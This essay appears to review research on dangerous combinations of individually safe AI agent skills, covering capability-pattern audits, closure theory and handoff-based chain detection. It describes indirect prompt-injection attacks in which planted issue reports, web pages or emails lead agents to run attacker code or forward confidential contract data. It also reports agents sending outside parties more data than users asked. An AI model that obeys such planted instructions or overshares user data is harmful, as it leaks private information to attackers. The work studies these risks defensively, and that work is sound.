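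The models chose among four verdicts:

- Valid: the required capabilities are real and the harm is plausible.
- False positive: at least one capability is an error of text matching, such as a passing mention in the documentation.
- Benign by context: the capabilities are real, but no plausible use of the skills would lead to the harm.
- Unclear: the evidence is insufficient.

A human reviewer then checked all 200 matches and recorded a final verdict on the same form. The reviewer could see both models' verdicts and explanations. A "valid" verdict means the reviewer found the combination plausible after reading about the skills. Nobody ran the skills or tried an attack at this stage.

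The reviewer judged 39 of the 200 matches to be valid:

| Models' verdicts | Matches | Valid according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both valid | 16 | 16 |
| Only GPT-5.5 valid | 36 | 20 |
| Only Claude valid | 5 | 3 |
| Neither valid | 143 | 0 |

Most of SkillReact's matches were ruled out. Li, Fu and colleagues found a similar excess in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026). Linking 1,062 popular ClawHub skills by coarse risk tags produced 829,462 links, and attacks along a sample of them succeeded in 16.5% of trials. That figure is an attack success rate, so its closeness to SkillReact's 18.2% is probably a coincidence.

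### How the 18.2% is calculated

The reviewer judged the same number of matches for each pattern, but some patterns are far more common than others. Reverse shell accounts for 56 matches in the whole collection and data exfiltration for 33,708. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each pattern's share of valid verdicts by its share of all 78,878 matches:

estimated valid share = Σ (matches for the pattern / 78,878) × (valid verdicts / 20)

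| Pattern | Weight | Valid out of 20 | Estimated valid matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 42.7% | 2 | 3,371 |
| Environment exfiltration | 22.6% | 5 | 4,452 |
| Credential theft | 17.2% | 5 | 3,392 |
| Lethal trifecta | 8.9% | 5 | 1,749 |
| System reconnaissance exfiltration | 3.8% | 3 | 445 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.5% | 9 | 529 |
| Persistent backdoor | 1.3% | 5 | 256 |
| Dropper | 1.0% | 2 | 80 |
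| Lateral movement | 1.0% | 2 | 78 |
| Reverse shell | 0.07% | 1 | 3 |

The last column adds up to about 14,354 valid matches, or 18.2% of the 78,878 total. The researchers give 14,356 because they multiply the rounded percentage by the total. Their 95% confidence interval is 11.3% to 27.4%, or roughly 8,900 to 21,600 matches. All these matches are among the 1,520 skills in the sample, and the rest of ClawHub would add more.

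The audit changes how the patterns rank. Data exfiltration has nearly twice as many matches as environment exfiltration but fewer estimated valid ones. Privilege escalation has the highest share of valid verdicts, at 9 in 20, but is too rare to affect the total much.

With equal weights for all patterns, the estimate would be 39 out of 200, or 19.5%. Wang and colleagues report an interval of 16.5% to 22.5% for this estimate. That looks too narrow, since a standard calculation for ten groups of 20 gives about 14% to 25%.

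### From matches to pairs

A user installs pairs of skills, so the number of risky pairs is more useful than the number of valid matches. The audit does not directly report this number, because the reviewer generally judged each pair for only one pattern, even if the pair matched several.

Wang and colleagues project the number of real risks in two ways. The first assumes that candidate pairs are valid at the same rate as matches, which is 18.2%. About 8,567 of the 47,075 candidates would then be real risks, or 4.05% of all pairs of individually safe skills, with an interval of 2.52% to 6.10%. The second sets an upper limit. Every risky pair has at least one valid match, so the 14,356 valid matches could belong to at most 14,356 risky pairs, or 6.78% of all pairs of individually safe skills.

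The same data support a tighter cap and a minimum for the number of risky pairs. A pair that could plausibly leak both files and credentials could plausibly leak either, so a valid lethal-trifecta match should come with valid matches for data exfiltration and credential theft. Each of the estimated 1,749 valid trifecta pairs would then account for three matches, and subtracting the two extra matches per pair leaves at most 10,856 risky pairs. The minimum is 4,452, the estimated number of valid environment-exfiltration matches, because each of those matches belongs to a different pair.

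| Estimate | Risky pairs | Share of all safe pairs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4,452 | 2.1% | Nothing about how matches overlap |
| Wang and colleagues' projection | 8,567 | 4.05% | Pairs are valid at the same rate as matches |
| Tighter cap | 10,856 | 5.1% | A valid trifecta match is also valid for data exfiltration and credential theft |
| Wang and colleagues' cap | 14,356 | 6.78% | Nothing about how matches overlap |

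All four figures are calculated as if the audit's results were exact. The 6.78% cap, for instance, would be about 10% at the upper end of the confidence interval. The researchers acknowledge that the cap is an estimate, and they do not treat 4.05% as a lower limit, because valid matches may cluster in a few pairs.

### How much depends on a few verdicts

Data exfiltration accounts for 42.7% of the weight in the overall estimate, and its own estimate is based on 20 verdicts, of which 2 were "valid". Each verdict represents about 1,685 matches. If the reviewer had decided one differently, the overall estimate would have moved by 2.1 percentage points.

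Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several ways of calculating intervals on simulated data with between 3 and 100 cases. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. For yes-or-no data, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 2 out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.8% to 30.1%. If the data-exfiltration rate varied over this range and the other rates stayed at their estimates, the overall figure would range from about 15% to 27%.

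The verdicts are also not fully independent. All 1,176 privilege-escalation matches involve one of 14 skills with process spawn, so the 20 that the reviewer judged must include at least one of these skills more than once. A single wrong or unusual label could therefore affect several verdicts. The researchers' bootstrap for the audit draws each verdict separately, so it doesn't account for this overlap.

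### One reviewer who had seen the models' answers

The reviewer, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with the two models in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. The models may have been right every time, or the reviewer may have been influenced by seeing their answers first. People who see a suggested answer before deciding often drift toward it, an effect called anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much seeing a model's labels first can sway human labelers. In the study, 410 paid online workers labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five workers per excerpt. When workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than whether a skill uses the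 network, and a security researcher may be harder to sway than a paid online worker. But judging whether a harm is "plausible" also leaves room for interpretation.

Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Wang and colleagues used models from different developers, which should reduce shared mistakes, but both models received the same prompt, including SkillReact's own labels and snippets.

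Anchoring could have biased the estimate in either direction, but it had more room to lower it, because the models jointly rejected 143 matches and jointly accepted only 16. If a reviewer who had not seen the models' answers had found a real risk in one in ten of the rejected matches, the number of valid verdicts would have risen from 39 to 53. The estimate also depends on the rater. Claude accepted 21 matches and GPT-5.5 accepted 52, which give unweighted valid shares of 10.5% and 26%, compared with the reviewer's 19.5%.

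The researchers acknowledge the risk of anchoring and call for a second reviewer and for reviewers to record their verdicts before seeing the models' answers. Xiong and Zhang used both safeguards in their audit of ClawHub's scanners.

### Pairs that users are likely to install

The candidate rate counts every pair equally, whether thousands of people use both skills or nobody does. In Xiong and Zhang's June data on ClawHub, the most popular tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, while half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer.

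The Apple Notes skill has 1,302 recorded installations. Wang and colleagues found usage figures for 62 skills that would complete the dropper pattern with it. Those 62 have 706 installations in total, and only 13 have ten or more. The three most popular have 136, 95 and 78. Many of the 62 pairs may therefore have no user who has installed both skills. The share of users with a risky combination could be lower or higher than the share of risky pairs, depending on which skills people choose and how many they install.

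## From pairs to larger sets of installed skills

An agent with ten skills in one session contains 45 pairs of skills. Under SkillReact's policy, checking pairs is enough to catch every unsafe set of individually safe skills, but some other policies would require checking larger sets too. Among skills that each pass the policy, about one in five random pairs is a candidate, while a random set of five skills has about a three-in-four chance of containing at least one candidate pair.

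### How capabilities combine in Spera's framework

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general theory of how capabilities combine, on which Wang and colleagues draw.

In this theory, a capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights or querying a database. A rule has one or more capabilities as conditions and one or more as results. It fires only when all of its conditions are present, and the system then gains the results. A collection of rules is a directed hypergraph, in which the nodes are capabilities and each rule is an arrow that can start from several nodes at once.

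The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything a system can eventually do if it starts with A. An algorithm can compute it by applying every rule whose conditions are all in the set, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list.

Spera illustrates closure with a trip to Paris. A system that can interpret a travel request gains the ability to search flights, search hotels and check visa requirements. A system that can only look up the traveler's profile gains nothing, because no rule has the profile as its sole condition. A system that starts with both capabilities can also compare prices, which requires the profile and both searches. It can then book the flight and the hotel, and after five rounds it has all twelve capabilities in the example, whereas the first two systems have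 only five between them.

Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls a set A safe if cl(A) contains none of them. The smallest example of a failure has two permitted capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

For skills, u₁ could be file-read access, u₂ outbound network access, and f the ability to leak private files. The example proves that safe sets are not closed under union, so two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one.

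Spera writes that this failure cannot occur in a "pairwise graph", meaning a model in which every arrow runs from one capability to one other, so that having the first is always enough to get the second. In such a model, anything that two agents can reach together, one of them could already reach alone. The term does not refer to checking skills two at a time. SkillReact checks skills in pairs, but it merges the two profiles and looks for patterns that require several capabilities at once, so it can detect the failure in the three-capability example.

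### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that would become safe if it lost any one of its capabilities. The three-capability example has two such sets, {u₁, u₂} and {f}. Spera proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. Anyone with a complete list of these sets could therefore check any group by comparing its capabilities with the list.

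Checking components one at a time is enough only if every minimal unsafe set contains a single capability. If a set contains more than one, two components that are each safe can together have all of its capabilities.

SkillReact's policy fits this framework. Each forbidden pattern becomes a rule that results in a policy violation, and no rule's result is a condition of another rule. Apart from the violation itself, the minimal unsafe sets are the seven two-capability patterns, because each of the other three patterns contains one of them.

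Spera's framework also allows chains of rules, which SkillReact does not use. Suppose that network outbound and file write together let an agent plant a downloaded program, and that this ability together with process spawn lets it run the program. If only running the program is forbidden, {network outbound, file write, process spawn} is a minimal unsafe set of three capabilities, although each rule has only two conditions. When rules can be chained, a policy designer therefore can't tell from their length how many skills to check together.

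There can be many minimal unsafe sets. For example, a forbidden result might require ten intermediate capabilities, each of which an agent can have from the start or gain from either of two others. An attacker has three options for each of the ten, so these 30 capabilities, not counting the forbidden result itself, form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal unsafe sets.

Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. But Spera's own method for computing closures can solve this problem in polynomial time. A set B is a minimal unsafe set if cl(B) contains something forbidden but the closure of B with any one capability removed does not. Checking this for a set of ten capabilities takes at most eleven closure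 computations, each of which is fast. If the problem were coNP-complete, this would prove that P = NP, which is still an open question.

The error appears to come from the starting problem of Spera's proof. Given a list of groups, a transversal is a set with at least one member from every group, and it is minimal if no member can be removed. Spera treats checking whether a set is a minimal transversal as coNP-complete, but this is also easy. One checks that the set has a member from every group and that, for each member, some group contains no other member of the set. The open question in *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* (Eiter, Gottlob and Makino) concerns the much larger task of computing all the minimal transversals. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) repeats the coNP claim. The mistake does not affect the proof that safe sets can have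 an unsafe union, and it has no practical consequence for SkillReact, whose eight capabilities allow only 256 profiles.

### What was already known

Spera concedes that the basic phenomenon was already known in mathematics from Horn clauses, which are logical if-then rules, and Petri nets, which model processes that run at the same time. Security researchers had also studied for decades how capabilities can be combined to gain extra privileges. Spera claims as new the formal treatment of this problem for AI agents, including the minimal example and the analysis of minimal unsafe sets.

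Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found rules with several conditions in 42.6% of them. This supports the choice of model, since ordinary tool use often requires several things at once. On a subset with realistic delays, a simple planner made "AND-violations" in 38.2% of the tasks that had such rules. In the first paper, an AND-violation is a scheduling error in which the planner starts a step before all of its conditions are present. *Capability Safety as Datalog* describes the same violations as safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden. The experiment did not measure that, so 38.2% is not a rate of unsafe combinations.

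Access control in companies is an older and closer comparison. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles such as "accounting" or "warehouse" and assigns people to those roles. A person with several roles has all of their permissions, much as an agent has the capabilities of all its skills. Separation of duty is the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive task alone. For example, an employee who can both order goods and authorize payment could pay for an order nobody else approved.

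Kuhn (1997) studied mutually exclusive roles, which no one person may hold together, as a way to enforce this principle. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, generalizes Kuhn's safety condition and analyzes how hard it is to enforce. The simplest policy it considers forbids any single user from holding all n permissions for a task. This policy has the same form as one of SkillReact's forbidden patterns, with a user in place of an agent and roles in place of skills.

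One can easily check a single user against this policy by collecting the permissions from all of the user's roles and seeing whether they include all n. The hard problem is deciding whether a list of mutually exclusive pairs of roles would stop every possible user from collecting all n permissions. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, a label that is justified here because the problem covers every assignment of roles that the list allows. They also show how to translate it into a standard logic problem that existing software often handles well.

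The equivalent question for a registry is whether a published list of incompatible skill pairs would keep every user safe. A program can answer this for short patterns. If a pattern has three capabilities, for example, the program can try every choice of up to three skills that supply them. This becomes difficult when a pattern is long and many skills supply each of its capabilities.

Li and colleagues also show that pairwise bans can be too restrictive. Banning every pair of roles enforces the simplest policy as long as no single role has all n permissions, but it limits each user to one role. If a task requires three roles and the goal is only to stop one person from holding all three, banning any two of them also excludes people who hold just those two and could not complete the task. They prove that a rule that excludes only people with all three roles must specify all three together.

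SkillReact makes a similar trade-off. Its data-exfiltration pattern forbids combining file read with network outbound, whether or not the agent sees untrusted content. Willison's trifecta includes exposure to untrusted content as a third condition. SkillReact's shorter pattern is simpler to check but flags many more combinations.

### Why checking pairs suffices for SkillReact's policy

Suppose that every skill in a set S is individually safe but that their combined profile contains one of the ten forbidden patterns. Then S must contain a candidate pair, for the following reasons:

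1. The combined profile contains a forbidden pattern of two capabilities. Seven of the ten patterns have exactly two. Of the other three, the lethal trifecta contains data exfiltration, lateral movement contains credential theft, and the dropper contains the persistent backdoor.
2. Call the two capabilities x and y. Each comes from some skill in S, so let A be a skill with x and B a skill with y.
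3. A and B are different skills. If one skill had both x and y, it would match the pattern on its own and would not be individually safe.
4. The combined profile of A and B contains both x and y, so A and B are a candidate pair.

By the same argument, a set of any size passes if every skill passes alone and every pair passes. These checks are enough because SkillReact's rules are simple. Spera remarks that the search for newly emerging capabilities cannot be split into separate checks on agents or pairs, but infers this from a result about how hard the problem is for rules in general.

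Wang and colleagues list studying only pairs as a limitation and note that a third skill can contribute a capability the other two lack. Under their ten patterns, this can change which pattern a set completes but not whether the set is unsafe. For example, a set might contain one skill with only file write, one with only process spawn and one with only network outbound. The first two form a candidate pair for the persistent backdoor, which has high severity, and neither of the other pairs is a candidate. All three together complete the dropper, which has critical severity. A tool that checked only pairs would flag this set but understate its severity.

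The proof fails at the first step if a policy has a minimal pattern of three capabilities. Willison's original trifecta is such a pattern if the policy forbids only the full combination:

| Installed skills | Properties present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes reader | Private data | Pass |
| Feed reader | Untrusted content | Pass |
| Messenger | External communication | Pass |
| Notes reader and feed reader | Private data, untrusted content | Pass |
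| Notes reader and messenger | Private data, external communication | Pass |
| Feed reader and messenger | Untrusted content, external communication | Pass |
| All three | Private data, untrusted content, external communication | Flag |

Here all three skills pass when checked individually and in pairs, and only a check of the full set finds the problem. In practice, some skills would have two of the properties. For example, a skill that can fetch any web address can also send data out as part of the address, so a pair that included it could have all three properties. But a registry could not count on every dangerous set including a skill like this.

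A small change to SkillReact's own policy would have the same effect. If a registry deleted the persistent backdoor pattern for causing too many false alarms, the dropper would become a minimal pattern of three capabilities. The file-write, process-spawn and network skills would then pass every pairwise check and fail only when all three were checked together. More generally, if the largest minimal unsafe set has m capabilities, checking every group of up to m skills is enough to find every unsafe combination, because completing a set takes at most one skill per capability.

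### Counting the combinations

A set of k skills contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 triples, and 2ᵏ − k − 1 subsets of at least two skills.

| Installed skills | Pairs | Triples | Subsets of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | About 1.1 quadrillion |

Finding out whether an installed set is safe doesn't require checking all the subsets in the last column. Removing skills never creates a violation, so if the combined profile of all 50 skills passes, every smaller selection from them passes too. One comparison of at most eight capabilities with ten patterns is enough, and it also works for minimal patterns of three or more.

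Smaller groups matter when someone wants to identify the skills responsible for a risk, or when a registry's operators want to list bad combinations before anyone installs them. The 651 individually safe skills in SkillReact's sample form 211,575 pairs and about 45.8 million triples. The 68,096 skills listed on ClawHub in July 2026 form about 2.3 billion pairs and 53 trillion triples.

Counting pairs can also overstate how much an agent's capabilities grow. Once an agent has one skill that reads files and one that uses the network, a second file reader adds another candidate pair but no new capability. It may still add risk, for example if the first skill opens only recipe files and the second opens tax returns. But SkillReact's profiles do not distinguish between the two.

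### How quickly a random set acquires a candidate pair

The figures below are rough estimates of how the chance of having a candidate pair grows with the number of installed skills. They are calculated from the published counts, not from observations of users.

Of the 651 individually safe skills, 212 have network outbound, about 218 others have at least one data-access capability (file read, credential access, environment read or system info), and about 221 have neither. Each network skill forms a candidate pair with each data-access skill, giving about 46,200 of the 47,075 candidates. The calculation ignores the remaining 860 or so, which complete only patterns with process spawn, so it slightly understates the chance.

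A set of k skills then has no candidate pair only if it lacks network skills or lacks data-access skills. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k skills from n. There are 439 skills without network outbound and 433 without data access, so the chance of at least one candidate pair is

1 − [C(439, k) + C(433, k) − C(221, k)] / C(651, k).

The subtraction inside the brackets keeps sets that lack both kinds of skill from being counted twice. Of all possible sets of five skills, 13.8% have no network skill, 12.9% have no data-access skill, and 0.4% have neither. So 26.3% of the sets contain none of these candidate pairs, and 73.7% contain at least one.

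| Skills drawn at random | Chance of at least one candidate pair | Chance if pairs were independent | Expected number of candidate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 22% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 44% | 53% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 74% | 92% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 42 |

The third column treats each pair in a set as a separate random draw. If a pair has probability p = 22.25% of being a candidate, a set of k skills, which contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, would then have at least one candidate with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2), or 92% for five skills. This overstates the chance because the pairs overlap, with each of the five skills belonging to four of the ten pairs. If none of the five skills uses the network, none of the ten pairs can match a network pattern. If two use the network and three read files, six pairs are candidates at once. Both calculations give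 an average of about 2.2 candidate pairs per set, but in real sets the candidates cluster, so more sets have none.

Based on the published counts, the size of the data-access group could be anywhere from 215 to 220, but no value in that range changes the percentages by more than one point.

Errors in the capability labels matter more, especially for file read, where SkillReact and a language model barely agreed beyond chance. One way to test their effect is to drop data exfiltration, the policy's most common pattern, while keeping the same 651 skills. Wang and colleagues' results for that case imply that about 120 skills would still conflict with the network skills. The chance that a random set contains at least one candidate pair would then fall from 74% to about 53% for five skills, and from 96% to about 85% for ten.

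These percentages also assume that every skill in the set passed the individual check, but most of the 1,520 skills that Wang and colleagues collected did not. If someone picked five of them at random, the chance that all five were individually safe would be 1.4%. The percentages therefore apply to a user or company that already screens out every skill the policy flags. For anyone else, a check of single skills would usually find a violation first.

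### How many real risks to expect

Most candidate pairs are not real risks. Based on Wang and colleagues' audit, an estimated 4.05% of all pairs of individually safe skills are real risks. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a random set of ten would contain 45 × 0.0405 = 1.8 real risks on average. A random set of 20 would contain 7.7. The published interval of 2.52% to 6.10% gives averages of 1.1 to 2.7 for ten skills and 4.8 to 11.6 for 20. Unlike the shortcut above, this calculation does not require the pairs to be independent, because clustering does not change the average number of risks.

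An average of 1.8 does not mean that nearly every set of ten contains a real risk. That depends on how the risky pairs are distributed, which the audit did not measure. Two invented cases with about the same overall rate show the range:

- If every candidate pair had the same independent 18.2% chance of being real, about 78% of random sets of ten would contain at least one real risk.
- If just 39 of the 212 network skills accounted for all the real risks, because each was dangerous with every data-access skill, the figure would be about 45%.

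The second case would be easier to handle, since a registry could concentrate on 39 skills. Wang and colleagues' published results cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because the reviewer judged about 200 pairs scattered across the collection. Judging one network skill against many partners would help to settle the question.

For small sets, the average number of real risks does put a firm upper limit on the chance of having at least one. At the estimated rate, five random skills have at most a 41% chance of containing a real risk, well below their 74% chance of containing a candidate pair.

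### The skills that people install together

Users do not choose skills at random, and their choices could raise or lower these figures. Someone who wants an agent to summarize documents and email the results will install both a file reader and a network skill. Someone who only wants help with local spreadsheets might install several file readers and nothing that uses the network. Popular skills also appear in far more agents, so the capabilities of a few dozen skills could matter more than the average across the registry.

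The most important missing number is how many skills a typical user has. Wang and colleagues report installations per skill, which don't show how those installations are spread across users. A thousand installations could belong to a thousand users with one skill each and no pairs, or to 50 users with 20 skills and 190 pairs each. Agent developers could find out by recording which skills are present in each session.

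## Whether data can pass from one skill to the other

A candidate pair of skills gives an agent every operation in a forbidden pattern. But to leak a contract, the agent also has to put the text that one skill read into a message that the other sends. It can't do this if it never sees the text or has no control over the message. SkillReact compares lists of capabilities and does not check for this connection. Two later tools check for it, and they report far fewer risky combinations.

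### How a handoff works

A handoff occurs when an agent passes one skill's output into another skill's input. Li, Fu and colleagues, who built a tool called KnotScryer to find dangerous handoffs, divide each use of a skill into three steps, in which the agent picks a skill, runs it, and reads the output. That output then influences which skill the agent picks next and what input it writes. The agent checks whether it may run each skill, but not whether one skill's output may go into another.

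In one example, an agent has one skill for inspecting projects on GitLab, a site that hosts code, and another for installing and running projects. An attacker can plant instructions in an issue report on a public project. When the agent inspects that project, the instructions can lead it to use the second skill to install and run a program the attacker has chosen.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an output can affect an agent's later actions. First, its content may reappear in a later request, often reworded. In one test scenario, a hidden instruction on a web page leads an agent to put a patient's diagnosis into a report, in wording that shares no exact phrase with the source. Second, an output may change which tool the agent uses without contributing any words to the request, as when a planted search result contains an instruction to submit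 the agent's findings to an outside address. Third, the agent may store text in memory and use it days later in another session.

A search for matching phrases would miss much of this. Treating every path from a source (where protected or untrusted data enters) to a sink (an operation where that data can do harm) as a leak would have the opposite problem. It would flag harmless reports, because an agent that reads web pages and then writes a report follows the same path whether or not the report contains anything confidential. Cai and colleagues compared their own tracking tool with an earlier one that relies on labels and known paths, using a benchmark of 400 scenarios that they built. Their tool had an F1 score of 0.928 and the earlier one 0.522, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect score is 1.

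Data also passes between tools in ordinary work, without an attacker. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,370 tests on five agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, using prompts that required the agent to take data from one tool to another. The agents followed the intended path in 2,337 tests. In 759 of these (32.5%), they sent an outside party more data than the user had asked to share or the task required. In a typical case, the user asks an agent to email an auditor the payment date from a transaction record, and the agent sends the card number as well. The results show that agents readily move data between tools when a task requires it. They do not show how often everyday requests connect two tools, because the prompts were written to require the transfer.

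Whether two skills connect also depends on the task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* gives the example of a skill that indexes files and a skill that writes reports. The two may be unrelated until a user wants the file names in a report. A tool that examines skills before they are used can therefore establish only that data could pass between them.

### KnotScryer's four conditions

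KnotScryer begins by summarizing each skill from its header, instructions and scripts. The summary lists the skill's inputs and outputs with their data types, sensitivity and origin, the effects the skill can have, and the passages that support each entry. The tool then links an output of one skill to an input of another if four conditions hold:

- Compatible types: the input accepts the kind of data that the output contains. A fixed table lists the allowed conversions, such as using a web address as text.
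- Visible output: the agent can see the output, for instance as returned text or as a file in its workspace.
- Controllable input: the agent can supply the input, for instance as an argument to a command or the body of a request.
- Evidence: passages in the two skills' files support the claims about visibility and control. A guess based on a description is not enough.

Two real skills from ClawHub are examples of what these conditions exclude. A security-audit skill writes its results to a local log that neither the agent nor other skills' users see, so the agent has no results to pass to another skill. The other skill requires a login token that the agent cannot supply, so the agent knows about the operation but can't trigger it. SkillReact would still count the capabilities of both skills.

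### The search from source to sink

Most handoffs are harmless, such as passing a document to a skill that summarizes it. KnotScryer therefore follows the links only from certain sources to certain sinks, under four policies:

| Policy | Source | Sink | What makes the path acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | Sending data out without authorization | Removal of the sensitive content, a decision to declassify it, or explicit authorization |
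| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or third parties | The agent's context or the task it is carrying out | Cleaning the content or isolating it from the context |
| Code execution | Code or commands | A shell or agent task that runs them | Explicit authorization |
| Fact poisoning | Content written to manipulate | Memory, configuration or other lasting storage | Cleaning the content or authorization to write |

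To find data exfiltration, the search starts at every output marked as private and records which skill the data came from. It abandons a path at any step that removes the sensitive content or asks for explicit authorization. If the private data reaches an unauthorized network operation, the search reports the path as a chain. SkillReact's data-exfiltration pattern has no equivalent of the private label or the authorization step.

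A chain can have more than two skills, and an intermediate skill can make an attack more likely to succeed. In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked one agent through chains of two to six skills. The attacks succeeded in 35.2% of trials with two skills, 55.4% with three and 21.8% with six. The researchers think an intermediate step helps by turning the data into something routine, such as an audit report, while further steps mostly add places where the chain can break.

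KnotScryer checks each chain it finds in two ways. It first sends a marker along the recorded path to confirm that nothing would stop the data. This check uses the skill summaries and does not run the skills, so it cannot reveal a mistake in a summary. A language model then judges whether some plausible task would lead an agent through the whole chain. The model can reject or downgrade a chain but cannot add one.

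### 612 chains among clean skills

Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labeled clean in May 2026 and found 612 chains. They then attacked every chain on an isolated network. They planted content where the source skill would read it, gave the agent a general task that used that skill, and observed whether the agent then ran the sink skill. They made at most two attempts on each chain with each combination of model and agent framework, the software that runs the model and its skills. The table gives the share of chains on which an attempt succeeded.

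| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 92.2% | 71.7% | 93.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 92.3% | 68.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 51.1% | 96.9% | 77.0% |
| Average | 80.0% | 71.7% | 86.0% | 79.2% |

The attacks worked on more than half of the chains in every combination, so the chains do not depend on one particular agent. No framework or model was consistently safest, though. OpenClaw had the lowest attack success rates for GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 but by far the highest for Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower average to a gateway that handles some skill calls and to protection against certain network requests, but this does not explain its high rate for Sonnet 4.6.

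A trial counts as a success if the agent read the planted content and then ran the sink skill. This is direct evidence of a handoff, which SkillReact's audit was not designed to provide. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a trial could succeed without stolen data arriving anywhere.

In one test, data did pass from one skill to the other and reach an attacker. A Hermes agent running GLM-5.1 had a skill for reading email and a skill for sending it. The inbox contained a finance officer's message with contract amounts and a message from an attacker posing as a business partner. The attacker asked the agent to forward the audit-related mail to an outside address and named the sending skill it should use. When the user asked the agent to check the mail and handle whatever was needed, it sent the contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker.

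As a control, the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the request with the same inbox. The agent refused to send the data, so the leak depended on the sending skill in this setup. But the control does not show what the agent would have done if the attacker had suggested another way to send the data, because the attacker's message still specified the removed skill by name.

### Chains that Cisco's scanner would have broken

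ClawHub rated every skill in the 612 chains clean, but Cisco's scanner labeled at least one skill unsafe in 522 of the chains. Its labels were missing or incomplete for another 6. Only 84 chains (13.7%) consist wholly of skills that it labeled safe.

A user who refused every skill that Cisco's scanner flags would have broken up 522 chains without any analysis of combinations, but would also have lost some useful skills. Li and colleagues reply that an alert about one skill does not identify the other skill that completes the chain. That is a fair point, but the scanner still flagged at least one skill in each of the 522 chains. The 84 chains are the clear cases of what per-skill scanning misses, because both ClawHub's review and Cisco's scanner passed every skill in them.

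### What the conditions gain and what they lose

Li and colleagues tested whether the four conditions matter by comparing KnotScryer with two simpler methods on 1,062 popular ClawHub skills. Label matching links any skill whose output has a risky label to any skill whose input has a sensitive one. Type matching links outputs to inputs of a compatible type. The researchers drew 500 links at random from each method and attacked them on all three frameworks with GLM-5.1.

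| Method | Result on the 1,062 popular skills | Success rate with GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 829,462 links | 16.5% |
| Type matching | 1,047,207 links | 18.2% |
| KnotScryer | 13 chains | 85.6%, measured on the 612 chains from all 13,598 skills |

KnotScryer's results are much more likely to work, but the table exaggerates the effect of the handoff conditions alone because it compares single links with finished chains. KnotScryer drew 85.3% fewer links than type matching, but that still left about 154,000. The source-to-sink search, its limits and the later checks narrowed these to 13 chains. The success rates also come from different sets of skills. The researchers report only that each of the 13 chains worked on at least one framework.

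The random samples also allow a rough estimate of how many chains KnotScryer misses. If 16.5% of the label links work, the popular skills have about 137,000 working links. Label links worked 40.8% of the time on Hermes but only 1.6% on OpenCode, and even the lower rate would give about 13,000 working links. Several links may join the same two skills, and some may lead to nothing harmful, but 13 chains still look like a small fraction of what an attacker could use. Li and colleagues make no claim about KnotScryer's recall because nobody knows the full set of exploitable chains.

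Their ablation, which removed one condition at a time, supports the same conclusion. Without the requirement of a visible output, KnotScryer found 126 chains among the popular skills, and attacks succeeded on 40.0% of them. Without the requirement of a controllable input, it found 103, with a success rate of 33.2%. Both rates are far below the 85.6% with both conditions, so each condition removes many chains that don't work. But 40.0% of 126 is about 50 working chains on an average framework, and 33.2% of 103 is about 34, compared with at most 13 under both conditions. The conditions make a report more reliable, but they also exclude some chains that agents will carry out.

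### How label matching connects nearly everything

Li and colleagues modeled their label-matching method on SkillProbe, an auditing system by Guo and colleagues. SkillProbe labels each skill by what is risky about its output and what is sensitive about its input, and nine rules define which combinations of labels are dangerous. One rule matches skills that output credentials with skills that send data off the machine. Matching labels is fast because the work grows with the number of skills and rules, not the number of possible combinations. SkillProbe then has a language model simulate possible attack paths and cite passages from the skills' files.

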